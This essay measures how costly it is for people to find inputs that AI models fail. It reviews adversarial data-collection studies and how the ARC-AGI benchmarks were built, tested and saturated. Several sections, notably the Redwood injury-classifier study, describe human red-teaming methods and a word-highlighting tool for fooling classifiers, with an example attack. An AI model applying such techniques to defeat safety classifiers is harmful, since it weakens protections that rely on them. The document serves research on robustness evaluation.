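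The share of apparent failures that people confirmed on checking also fell, from 62% in the first round to 49% in the second. Faulty items would produce this pattern, because models keep "failing" them even as they improve.

The average numbers of tries published in the table probably understate the full effort. Workers wrote about 5.5 statements for every verified failure when the verified rate was 18.33%, and about 12.4 when it was 8.07%. The table's averages are much lower, perhaps because they leave out passages where the worker gave up. By either count, the number of attempts roughly doubled.

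It is hard to say how much of that increase came from the change in models. The first target was BERT, a language model from 2018. The later targets were groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger successor, also trained on the earlier failures. But Nie and colleagues also raised the limit on tries per passage from 5 to 10, which would by itself increase the average, and they paid more in later rounds. Workers may also have improved, since their time per try on Wikipedia passages fell from about 59 seconds in the first round to 46 in the third.

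### A target that never changes

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a much better-controlled version. They compared three methods of collecting data, using each for 20 rounds of 550 statements. In the first, workers wrote statements without seeing a model. In the second, they tried to fool a *frozen target*, a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout. In the third, they tried to fool an *updated target*, which started as the same model but was trained further after every round on all the statements written against it so far.

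The task was a simpler form of NLI, in which a statement either definitely follows from the passage or doesn't. All the statements were about the same ten paragraphs from old books, including a biography of Michael Faraday and a report on yellow fever. A worker wrote ten statements about one paragraph, saw the model's prediction after each, and earned a bonus for every one that fooled the model and passed a check. For the check, at least three other people labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the statement was kept only if four of the five agreed.

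Wallace and colleagues ran the three methods in parallel at the same time of day, and nobody could work on more than one. Each round took about 24 hours.

The fooling rate, which here counts only statements that people answered correctly and the model didn't, stayed roughly constant against the frozen target and fell against the updated one. The rate against the frozen target still varied between rounds, which Wallace and colleagues attributed to differences between workers.

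To see why the frozen target is so useful, suppose that the fooling rate depends on how effective the workers are in round $t$, written $s_t$, and on how prone the model is to failure, written $m_t$. The frozen target keeps its original value, $m_0$. If workers change in the same way under both methods, then

$$\frac{\text{rate against updated target}}{\text{rate against frozen target}} = \frac{s_t\, m_t}{s_t\, m_0} = \frac{m_t}{m_0}$$

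Dividing the rate at which workers fool the updated target by the rate at which they fool the frozen target cancels out changes in the workers' effectiveness, leaving only the change in the model. As an invented example, suppose the rate falls from 30% to 12% against the updated target and from 30% to 24% against the frozen one. Without the frozen target, the model would seem to fail 40% as often as before. But the workers have become a fifth less effective, perhaps because they are tired or have used up their best ideas. After correcting for that, the model fails half as often as before.

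In the real experiment, workers wrote 1,100 statements about each paragraph and fooled the frozen model about as often at the end as at the start. Little correction is therefore needed, and the fall in their success rate against the updated model came mainly from changes in the model.

The flat rate doesn't show whether workers were still finding new *kinds* of failure, because they could keep using a trick that worked. If the target is updated, the next round of training may remove that trick. Workers wrote more varied statements against the updated target. The average similarity between a statement and its closest neighbour was 39.5, compared with 41.9 for the frozen target, a small but statistically significant difference.

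The two groups of workers also wrote differently. Statements written against the updated target averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.9 for the frozen target, and their grammar grew more complex over the rounds. Workers seem to have tried more difficult statements when the model was harder to fool. If that made them more effective, the simple ratio understates how much the model improved.

The comparison is also limited evidence about the effect of tiredness. The 104 people who worked against the frozen target wrote an average of about 106 statements each, so a tired worker could stop and someone fresh could take over. A small team that searches for months may well slow down.

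The updated model's improvement was also quite narrow. Wallace and colleagues had experts write about 1,000 more statements on the same ten paragraphs, this time without trying to fool a model. People labelled 93.2% of them correctly, and the best model trained on data from the updated-target method reached 84.4%. But on two unrelated NLI tests, that model did about as well as it had before any of this training. If Wallace and colleagues had moved to ten new paragraphs, workers would probably have found failures about as easily as in the first round. This is a small example of the patching hypothesis, with paragraphs instead of formats, because the discovery cost rose on the paragraphs used in training and probably hardly anywhere else.

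The same design could work with a frontier model if the developer kept an old version available and unchanged, and searchers attacked the old and new versions during the same weeks.

### Searchers who learn

When a model doesn't change, a rising success rate can also show that the people trying to fool it are improving. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe trying to write 100 questions that would fool a fixed reading model. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. One annotator working alone fooled the model with none of the questions in the first session, then with 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three.

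The sample is small, with 49 questions and 21 successes before verification, but it shows how the annotators were learning to fool the model. The model tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, and the model would leave part of it out. Questions that asked both "what" and "why" also worked well. The annotators recommend keeping a list of successful tricks, which would save work in later searches.

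The lone annotator needed 25 minutes and 37 seconds per success, two people working together needed just over 46 minutes of combined time, and three needed about 74. The pairs fooled the model more often than the lone annotator did, with 51% of their questions compared with 43%, but each success took almost twice as much combined time because two people were working on it.

For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues trained 20 annotators to write hateful and harmless messages that a hate-speech detector would misclassify. They collected about 10,000 messages in each of four rounds and trained a new detector after each of the first three. The share of messages that fooled the detector fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. They say the annotators also became more skilled and wrote harder messages over time, so the drop may understate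 how much the detectors improved.

One way to check is to give the same messages to every detector. The table uses test messages from the fourth round. Its last column shows macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to hateful and harmless messages.

| Detector | Share of messages that tricked it in its own round | Score on round-four messages |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54.7% | 60.9 |
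| Round 2 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

The fooling rate was a poor guide to how much the detectors improved on later messages. It fell most between the first two rounds, but the second detector was no better than the first on round-four messages. The second detector had learned a lot about first-round messages, where its score was twice as high, but that didn't carry over. The third detector was much better on the later messages, yet its fooling rate fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

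Changes in procedure may explain part of the mismatch. From the second round on, half of the messages were small edits of other messages, and annotators wrote these edits without seeing the detector's response. In the second round they also received advice about the detector's likely weaknesses, and in the third they drew on real hateful posts. Subtle hostility also grew from 15% of the hateful messages in round two to 29% in round four. It tricked the detectors 46.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for explicit threats. A shift towards subtle messages can keep the fooling rate high even if the detector improves on every type.

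Agreement between the checkers also fell, from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. As the detectors improved, the search seems to have shifted partly towards messages that people were unsure about. These don't count as tasks that people find easy, even if they fool the model.

### The same task with weaker and stronger targets

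*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) kept the procedure the same and changed only the target model. Workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages for three different models, none of which received further training during the search. A worker earned $2 for a batch of up to five questions that beat the model.

| Target model | Score on a standard reading test | Fooling rate | Mean time per batch | Questions that passed the human check |
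|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 87.95% |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 85.41% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 82.63% |

RoBERTa's shortfall from a perfect score on the standard test was 72% smaller than BiDAF's, but workers still fooled it about three-quarters as often. Based on the fooling rate and the human check, workers needed 1.9 candidates per valid failure for BiDAF and 2.8 for RoBERTa, an increase of 44%. Improvement on the standard test was therefore a poor guide to how much harder the model was to fool. Time was also an imperfect guide, since workers finished batches slightly faster with RoBERTa than with BERT, even though RoBERTa was harder to fool.

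These questions weren't necessarily easy for people. The workers' instructions described the model as quite smart and told them to "Ask hard questions to stand a chance". A question passed the human check if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. When Bartolo and colleagues picked one of those people at random, that person's answer matched exactly for 62.6% of the BiDAF test questions and 58.7% of the RoBERTa ones. Some mismatches may only be differences in wording, but a stricter test of "easy" would reject many of these questions. The rise in the cost of finding questions that people find easy could therefore be larger or smaller than 44%.

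Comparing different formats is harder still. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) reports that annotators needed about 5 tries and 4 minutes to fool a model with a question about an image. The paper concludes that fooling models is much easier with images than with NLI, because a much larger share of the questions were verified failures. But the averages for all three rounds of Adversarial NLI were only slightly higher, at 5.7 tries and 4.7 minutes. The two studies may have counted tries differently, and until studies use the same definition of a try, their results can't show that one format is cheaper to search than another.

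### Minutes per failure, with and without a better tool

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured something very close to discovery cost in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they trained a small language model to detect when the next sentence of a story introduces an injury, and contractors tried to write injuries that this classifier would miss. In one example, a character insists that he is fine, and when a friend tells him to look at his hand, he asks what about it. The next sentence is "It's your only one!" Most readers will see at once that he has lost a hand, but the classifier missed it.

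Two other contractors checked each success in the main test, and a third settled disagreements. Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time, including time spent on failed attempts, by the number of successes. They compared the original classifier with one that had adversarial training, meaning training on failures found by earlier attacks. In a smaller experiment, they compared contractors with and without a search tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements. The table gives the mean minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals.

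| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to fool the classifier, with or without the tool, and the tool cut that time by 35% to 41%. If Ziegler and colleagues had introduced the tool and the training at the same time, they would have seen the time rise from 20 minutes to 26 and might have thought the classifier had hardly improved. When people tested the new classifier without the tool, they needed 44 minutes. Comparisons like this can show whether failures remain easy to find because search tools have improved or because models have a permanent stock of them.

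In the main test, in which everyone had the tool, each contractor received a randomly chosen classifier each day, without knowing which it was, and worked on every classifier for at least three days. Practice and tiredness should therefore have affected all the classifiers about equally. This design serves the same purpose as Wallace and colleagues' frozen target, and it is probably easier to arrange with a small team.

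Failures in ordinary use did not necessarily halve when the cost doubled. On ordinary story material, both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. The classifier may also have mainly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. The cost of finding failures measures how well a model resists one kind of search, which may be only loosely related to how often it fails elsewhere.

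Some failures also became less serious. Against the trained classifier, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a story that only implied a character had died. In a small blind comparison, one researcher rated ten examples for each classifier and found that they became somewhat less blatant. But members of the research team could still find blatant failures with the same tool, partly because they used different tactics. So the contractors weren't finding failures at the lowest possible price, which is what Schechter's method would try to find.

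Examples that fooled the trained classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of the weaknesses had probably been there from the start. Contractors hadn't needed to use them while easier ones were available. Retraining can create new failures while removing old ones, but it doesn't seem to have created many here.

### What the extra effort costs

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced a website where people try to fool current models on several kinds of language task. They report that creating and checking an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 per example for two older NLI datasets whose writers weren't trying to fool a model. Wallace and colleagues found that examples from the updated-target method cost about twice as much as ordinary ones.

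Kiela and colleagues attribute the extra cost to failed attempts and human checks. They expected the cost to rise in later rounds as models became more robust, and thought that linguists who can probe a model's weak points would become essential. The price comparison doesn't test whether the cost rises, because it compares two ways of collecting data at roughly one level of model ability. Testing that would require prices for the same kind of search against successive models.

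The $1.00 figure is also ambiguous, because it could be the average cost per statement written or the cost per verified failure. Only 9.52% of the statements in Adversarial NLI were verified failures, so under the first reading each failure cost about $10 rather than $1. That tenfold difference could easily be larger than any change caused by better models.

Kiela and colleagues argue that the higher price may be worth paying, because examples that fool a model could stay useful for longer. An example that costs twice as much is worth it if it stays useful more than twice as long. It is therefore worth measuring how long these examples stay useful as well as how much they cost.

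### Scoring how long failures last

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score for this called AdvScore. It starts from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the skill of the people answering them. The chance that a person or model answers a question correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\beta - \theta)}}$$

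Here $\beta$ is the skill of the person or model, $\theta$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\gamma$ is how sharply the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. If skill equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. An ambiguous question has a $\gamma$ near zero, because more skill barely helps.

For each question, Sung and colleagues calculate this chance for a typical skilled person and a typical skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The difference between the two is the margin, $\mu$. The score is then

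$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

The term $\delta$ measures disagreement among the most skilled people and lowers the score of questions that may be badly written. The term $\kappa$, which runs from 0 to 1, raises the score of questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. The score is positive when people have the advantage and negative when models do.

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four datasets, using 9,347 human responses and ten models released up to 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Trick Me, a set of quiz questions that people wrote to fool a model, had the highest score in 2020 but lost much of its advantage over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022. Sung and colleagues' own dataset, AdvQA, had the smallest decline and the highest score in 2024, at 0.31, compared with 0.13 for Trick Me. The researchers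 used AdvScore to reward AdvQA's writers, so its high score is less impressive than one on an independent measure would be.

These results give mixed support to the idea that examples which fool a model stay hard for models longer. A proper test would compare them with ordinary questions of the same age and type. The choice of model to fool also matters, since questions that fool a strong model may stay hard longer than questions that fool a weak one.

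AdvScore could improve a search by rejecting bad questions, but a question with a positive score isn't necessarily easy for people. The margin is 0.4 if skilled people have a 90% chance of answering correctly and skilled models 50%, but also if the people have a 50% chance and the models 10%. A search for tasks that people find easy would need a separate minimum for human success, and would have to test ordinary people as well as those with above-average scores.

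## How the three ARC-AGI versions were built and tested

Building an ARC-AGI benchmark takes specialists months or years, whereas the workers in those experiments usually wrote each sentence or question within minutes. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation he co-founded in 2024, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. For the last two, it has published how many tasks it tested on people and what it paid them, which is enough for a rough estimate of the cost of that testing. Inventing the tasks probably cost more, but there are hardly any figures for that.

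### What the tasks look like

An ARC-AGI-1 task is a puzzle on a grid of coloured squares. It starts with a few examples, usually three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the output for a new input, and gets two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A typical rule is that objects fall down. The examples might show coloured shapes floating in the input and resting at the bottom in the output, and the solver would then draw new shapes at the bottom.

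ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles usually combine several rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe one in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. A rectangle with two holes, for instance, gives the colour for any shape with two holes. The solver has to recognise the key, count the holes in each shape and colour the shape to match. In another, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape.

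ARC-AGI-3 consists of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The only instruction is to win, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to change a symbol to match an object, then bring it to that object. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

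### Who made the tasks and who checked them

The table compares the three versions. The figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | François Chollet | ARC Prize staff and partners, plus unused tasks from earlier versions | In-house game studio |
| Candidates tried on people | No published figure | 1,417 | 414 |
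| Items kept | 800 public and 100 private, plus 100 semi-private added in 2024 | 240 hidden, plus public ones | 135 games, of which 110 are hidden |
| Human testers | 2, for the private tasks | 407 | 486 |
| Pass rule | No published rule | At least two people solve at least part of the task within two attempts | At least two of ten people finish every level |
| Human solving time | About 30 seconds | Mean of 2.7 minutes | Median of 8.1 minutes for a whole game |

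The two people who checked ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved all of them. This showed that each task was solvable, but two people are too few to show how the public would do. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later tested the public tasks on 1,732 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. About 12 people tried each training task and about 10 tried each evaluation task, with average scores of 76% and 64% respectively.

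For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize brought volunteers from many occupations into a conference room, up to 34 at a time, for 90-minute sessions. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids (some tasks have more than one), and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Extra candidate tasks cost little to test, so ARC Prize made more than it needed. It then removed a task if the same program could probably solve it and another task, and balanced the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them.

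*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts more than 300 tasks that fewer than two people solved, roughly a fifth of the candidates. That fraction is the closest figure in the ARC record to the share of tasks rejected because people failed them. The designers presumably thought people could do these tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says that the foundation kept the rejected tasks as possible material for a harder benchmark.

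ARC-AGI-2 tasks seem to take people five to seven times as long as ARC-AGI-1 tasks, assuming that an ARC-AGI-1 task takes about 30 seconds on average. That figure comes from the *ARC-AGI-3* report, which doesn't cite a source for it. The report also gives an average of about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but Chollet and colleagues give a mean of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) and, for solved tasks, a median of 132 seconds. If they timed each test grid separately, a whole task would take about 210 seconds, which is still well short of 300.

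### Inside the ARC-AGI-3 game studio

ARC Prize hired game developers, and its report thanks 17 of them by name. They first tried Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow for frequent changes and built their own. Each game went through four stages:

1. The developer writes a description of the idea, and the team reviews it.
2. The developer builds a prototype and tests it with colleagues.
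3. Members of the public play the game.
4. If enough of them finish it, the game is ready to go into one of the benchmark's sets.

Developers got the most done with three or four games in progress at once. When too few people finished a game, its developer watched recordings to see where players got stuck, then revised it. To speed up revisions, ARC Prize ran small test sessions three days a week, whereas its ARC-AGI-2 sessions had been months apart.

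Automatic checks removed games that a player could win by luck. One program made up to a million random moves in each game, and the game failed the check if those moves beat any level after the tutorial. Another program mapped the possible positions to estimate how often random play would succeed, with a limit of one win in 10,000 tries. The 2025 preview had shown the need for such checks, because the winning AI agent made 255,964 moves using a slightly informed random search, and ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview's games were too easy to beat that way.

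The report says that thinking of new games was often harder than building them. This was probably due more to the studio's own rules than to a growing shortage of tasks that people can do and AI can't. Games couldn't use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", and they had to avoid resembling existing video games. Frontier models scored below 1% at launch, so the games could have been much easier for AI and still been too hard for it.

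Each game also had to differ from all the others. To test this, ARC Prize asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Under this rule, new ideas get harder to find as the collection grows, even if AI doesn't improve. The rule also makes each ARC-AGI-3 game closer to a new kind of failure than to another example of a known one, so its cost isn't comparable with that of one more sentence that fools a language model.

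ARC Prize kept 135 of the 414 candidate games, or 33%. This is only a rough acceptance rate, because the report doesn't explain why each of the others was left out, and a revised game may have been counted as a second candidate. Some of the excluded games were too hard for people. Others may have been unfinished, too similar to another game, or surplus.

About half of the recorded attempts seem to have been on games that aren't in the benchmark. Testers made 2,893 attempts in total, or about seven per candidate game, although ARC Prize says that ten people tried each game. The 25 public games account for 342 attempts, and ten for each of the 110 hidden games would make another 1,100. That leaves about 1,450 attempts for the 279 unused candidates, or roughly five each. ARC Prize may have dropped many of these candidates before ten people had played them. Or many people may have quit early,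 since a session of 30 moves or fewer didn't count as an attempt.

### What the human testing cost

ARC Prize paid ARC-AGI-3 testers $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. If each of the 486 participants came only once, the basic fees were

$$486 \times \$115 = \$55{,}890 \quad\text{to}\quad 486 \times \$140 = \$68{,}040$$

Dividing by the 135 games kept gives about $410 to $500 per game. This estimate is calculated from published figures and was not reported by ARC Prize. It is a lower bound because some people may have come more than once. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 participants instead of 486, which would lower the estimate by about 6%. Bonuses would have added at most about $14,500 in total, even if every recorded attempt had succeeded.

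Each attempt also cost more than the foundation's estimate of $12.78 per game, which assumes that each person tried about nine games in a session. The 2,893 recorded attempts average only six per person, which makes the fee $19 to $24 per attempt. Recorded play totalled 427.9 hours, or 53 minutes per person, so over a third of the paid time went on instructions, breaks, discarded sessions or plays too short to count.

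The cost per task also depends on whether a task is a game or a level. At six levels per game, the fees are about $69 to $84 per level, and many games have more than six. Counting levels as separate tasks would make a benchmark look much cheaper to check, but ARC-AGI-3's levels build on each other and wouldn't work as well separately.

Frontier models failed nearly everything at launch, so they also failed almost every game that passed the human check. If those games count as easy, the testers' basic fees of $410 to $500 per kept game are a rough lower estimate of the human-checking cost per failure. The fees leave out the room, the staff who ran the sessions and the developers' work. If, hypothetically, each candidate game took one developer a week at $2,000, the labour would cost $828,000, or about $6,100 per kept game, which is at least 12 times the testers' basic fees.

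There seems to be no published budget that shows the actual cost. ARC Prize has announced donations from AI labs to fund more and better games and the software behind them. Its 2024 tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, shows total expenses of $290,559. The filing describes programmes for prizes, model testing and a university tour, but has no separate entry for building tasks or testing them on people. It predates the first public ARC-AGI-3 games. It lists no salaries and reports that someone unrelated to the foundation paid its full-time president, so even a later filing might not include all the labour.

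### Whether the tasks stayed easy

The LessWrong post argues that ARC Prize's human scores changed meaning from one version to the next. ARC Prize's leaderboard gives people 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The 98% is the score of one person who tried all 100 private tasks, while the 100% means that at least two people solved each task, at least in part, so the higher score doesn't mean that ARC-AGI-2 is easier. The post estimates that the average tester solved 53% or less of the semi-private tasks, the set ARC Prize uses for its AI leaderboard.

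Other averages for ARC-AGI-2 are higher, partly because they cover different tasks. Chollet and colleagues report 62% for all the test grids people tried, including those from rejected tasks, and 75% for the tasks in the final set. The LessWrong writer suspects that the easier public training tasks raise the 75% figure. ARC Prize's website gives 60% but doesn't make clear which tasks that covers. Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66%, but that five to ten people together would have all the answers.

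ARC-AGI-1 wasn't very easy by this measure either. Online workers in the *H-ARC* study averaged 64% on its public evaluation tasks, not far above the 53% estimate for ARC-AGI-2. The conditions differed, since the *H-ARC* workers were unsupervised and earned $10 for five tasks. Still, much of the apparent drop from 98% comes from comparing two capable testers with a broader group of people. The increase in solving time is better evidence that the tasks got harder.

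Requiring only two people to succeed is a weak test of whether a task is easy. If a share $p$ of people can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^9$$

The rule is good at rejecting impossible games, but many games that most people can't finish would still pass. A game that only one in ten people can finish would pass 26% of the time, and one that one in five can finish would pass 62% of the time. ARC Prize could also revise a game and test it again, giving it another chance to pass.

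In ARC Prize's results for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Everyone finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 players finished bp35. More than half of the players finished in only six of the 25 games. The hidden games are probably harder, because ARC Prize deliberately made the public ones easier.

The human and AI scores in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) can't be compared directly. The human score of 100% means that at least two people finished each game. The AI score for each level is based on the number of moves people needed to complete it divided by the number the model needed, squared, so a model that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%. Many of the human testers would score far below 100% under these rules, because a player who completes three levels out of five can get at most 40% for the game. ARC Prize originally compared models with the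 second-best human player on each level, and later switched to the median of those who completed it. The median is more typical, but it still excludes people who didn't complete the level.

ARC Prize responds to the charge that "easy" has been loosened by saying that untrained members of the public have solved every item. It has some good evidence that the tasks don't need special training. In the ARC-AGI-2 tests, none of the recorded background factors, including occupation, technical experience and mathematical background, was clearly related to performance. In ARC-AGI-3, people who failed to finish a game often completed most of its levels. Among the ten best plays of the game bp35, the eight unsuccessful ones completed six to eight of the nine levels.

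The success rates may also understate what people can do. Testers who had 90 minutes and received a $5 bonus per success had a reason to skip tasks that looked difficult. In ARC-AGI-3, half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes. In ARC-AGI-2, looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so some of the recorded failures may come from people who barely tried.

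The LessWrong post also suggests that some ARC-AGI-2 tasks may have several reasonable answers, in which case people would fail through bad luck. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and allows two guesses for that reason. But the post reports that an AI system, Gemini Deep Think, scored 85%, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most human failures.

ARC Prize's reply therefore shows that ordinary people can solve the tasks, but not that most of them find the tasks easy. If ARC Prize had kept only games that more than half of players finished, and the hidden games were like the public ones, about 32 of the 135 would remain. The same testing fees would then come to about $1,700 to $2,100 per game, four times as much. The real increase might be smaller, because a studio following that rule would probably have designed easier games from the start. Most games also had only about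 a dozen players, so some that fell short may be games that most people could finish.

### Costs forced by better models and costs chosen for better tests

The next table compares testers' basic fees, excluding bonuses, across the three versions. All the amounts are calculated from the published numbers of people, attempts and candidates. The ARC-AGI-1 amounts use data from the later test by LeGris and colleagues because ARC Prize has no comparable data.

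| | Where people were tested | Total fees | Fee per attempt | Fee per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | Online | $17,000 | $2 | $22 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | In person | $59,000–77,000 | $4–6 | $42–55 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | In person | $56,000–68,000 | $19–24 | $135–164 |

The cost of an attempt rose about tenfold from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3, but stronger AI models don't account for all of the increase. Much of the rise from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 probably comes from testing people in person for over $100 a session instead of online for $10. ARC Prize did this to get reliable data under the same conditions for everyone. An attempt at ARC-AGI-3 cost about four times as much as one at ARC-AGI-2, mainly because the median attempt took 7.4 minutes instead of 2.3.

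The total fees for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were about the same, but the ARC-AGI-3 fees covered fewer attempts at longer tasks. ARC Prize may have had a fixed budget and tested as many games as it could afford. If so, the total would be weak evidence of how hard it was to find suitable games.

Several improvements in ARC-AGI-2 would have been worth making even if AI had not improved. Work on it began in late 2021, when the best entry in ARC-AGI-1's first competition had scored only 20%. ARC-AGI-1 had no proper human baseline, and its public evaluation tasks seemed easier than its private ones. Four competitions also reused the same 100 private tasks and published around 10,000 scores on them, which could gradually reveal what the tasks were like. The cost of fixing these problems doesn't mean that tasks AI fails had become harder to find.

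The designers made other changes in response to what software could do. Entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible programs, so ARC-AGI-2's designers looked for puzzles that resist this method. By the time they built ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also suspected that frontier models had trained on many puzzles resembling its own. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct ARC code for turning numbers into colours, although its prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the code. ARC Prize therefore made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games different from the public ones, and kept 110 of the 135 hidden. This raises the cost per game, because the developers can't just make variations on games they have already released.

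ARC Prize needed a new kind of task for ARC-AGI-3 because models had become much better at the old grid puzzles. It chose games to test whether AI can explore, set its own goals and plan. Tasks didn't have to take eight minutes, as these games do, for AI to fail them. A leading model failed Ding and colleagues' much shorter CAPTCHAs months after ARC-AGI-3 came out. The higher cost of testing an ARC-AGI-3 game is therefore weak evidence that easy tasks which AI fails had become scarce.

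## How long each ARC-AGI version stayed hard

ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for eleven months and ARC-AGI-3, on the more generous of two measures, for just over five months. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The sooner this happens, the less its builders get for their money, so the cost of finding tasks that AI fails depends partly on how long the tasks stay useful. These three lifetimes are weak evidence of a trend.

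### Scores from launch to saturation

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% |
| | Early 2024 | Best system | About 34% |
| | Late 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, within a $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| | December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Public reasoning models | Below 10% |
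| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

For years, bigger language models barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues note that developers scaled these models up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed around 34%. Language models working alone did much worse. They took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). This changed with o3, which reasons at length before answering and had trained on the benchmark's public training tasks.

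ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than half as long as ARC Prize expected. When ARC Prize (2025) launched it, language models without extended reasoning scored 0%. Co-founder Mike Knoop later said that the foundation's median estimate at launch was that the benchmark would stay useful for 24 months, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025). The 84.6% score that ended its useful life was verified on the semi-private tasks, according to Google's notes, which a commenter quotes on Hacker News. The best score in the public competition was much lower, at 24% in December 2025, according to ARC Prize, but that entry cost only $0.20 a task, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

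Scores on ARC-AGI-3 hardly rose in its first few weeks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that the best models were still below 1% at the start of May. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra got nearly everything right with one of two harnesses and earned about two-thirds of the available credit with the other. EconoTimes (2026) still gave those scores on 28 October, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

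### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on the model's moves and manages the model's memory. Memory matters in ARC-AGI-3 because a long game produces more text than a model can process at once.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is a minimal interface that treats every company's model the same way and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used roughly half as much text.

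The 62.7% score allows a like-for-like comparison with other companies' models, because ARC Prize can give them the same interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. In September, this score was still 37 points short of 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

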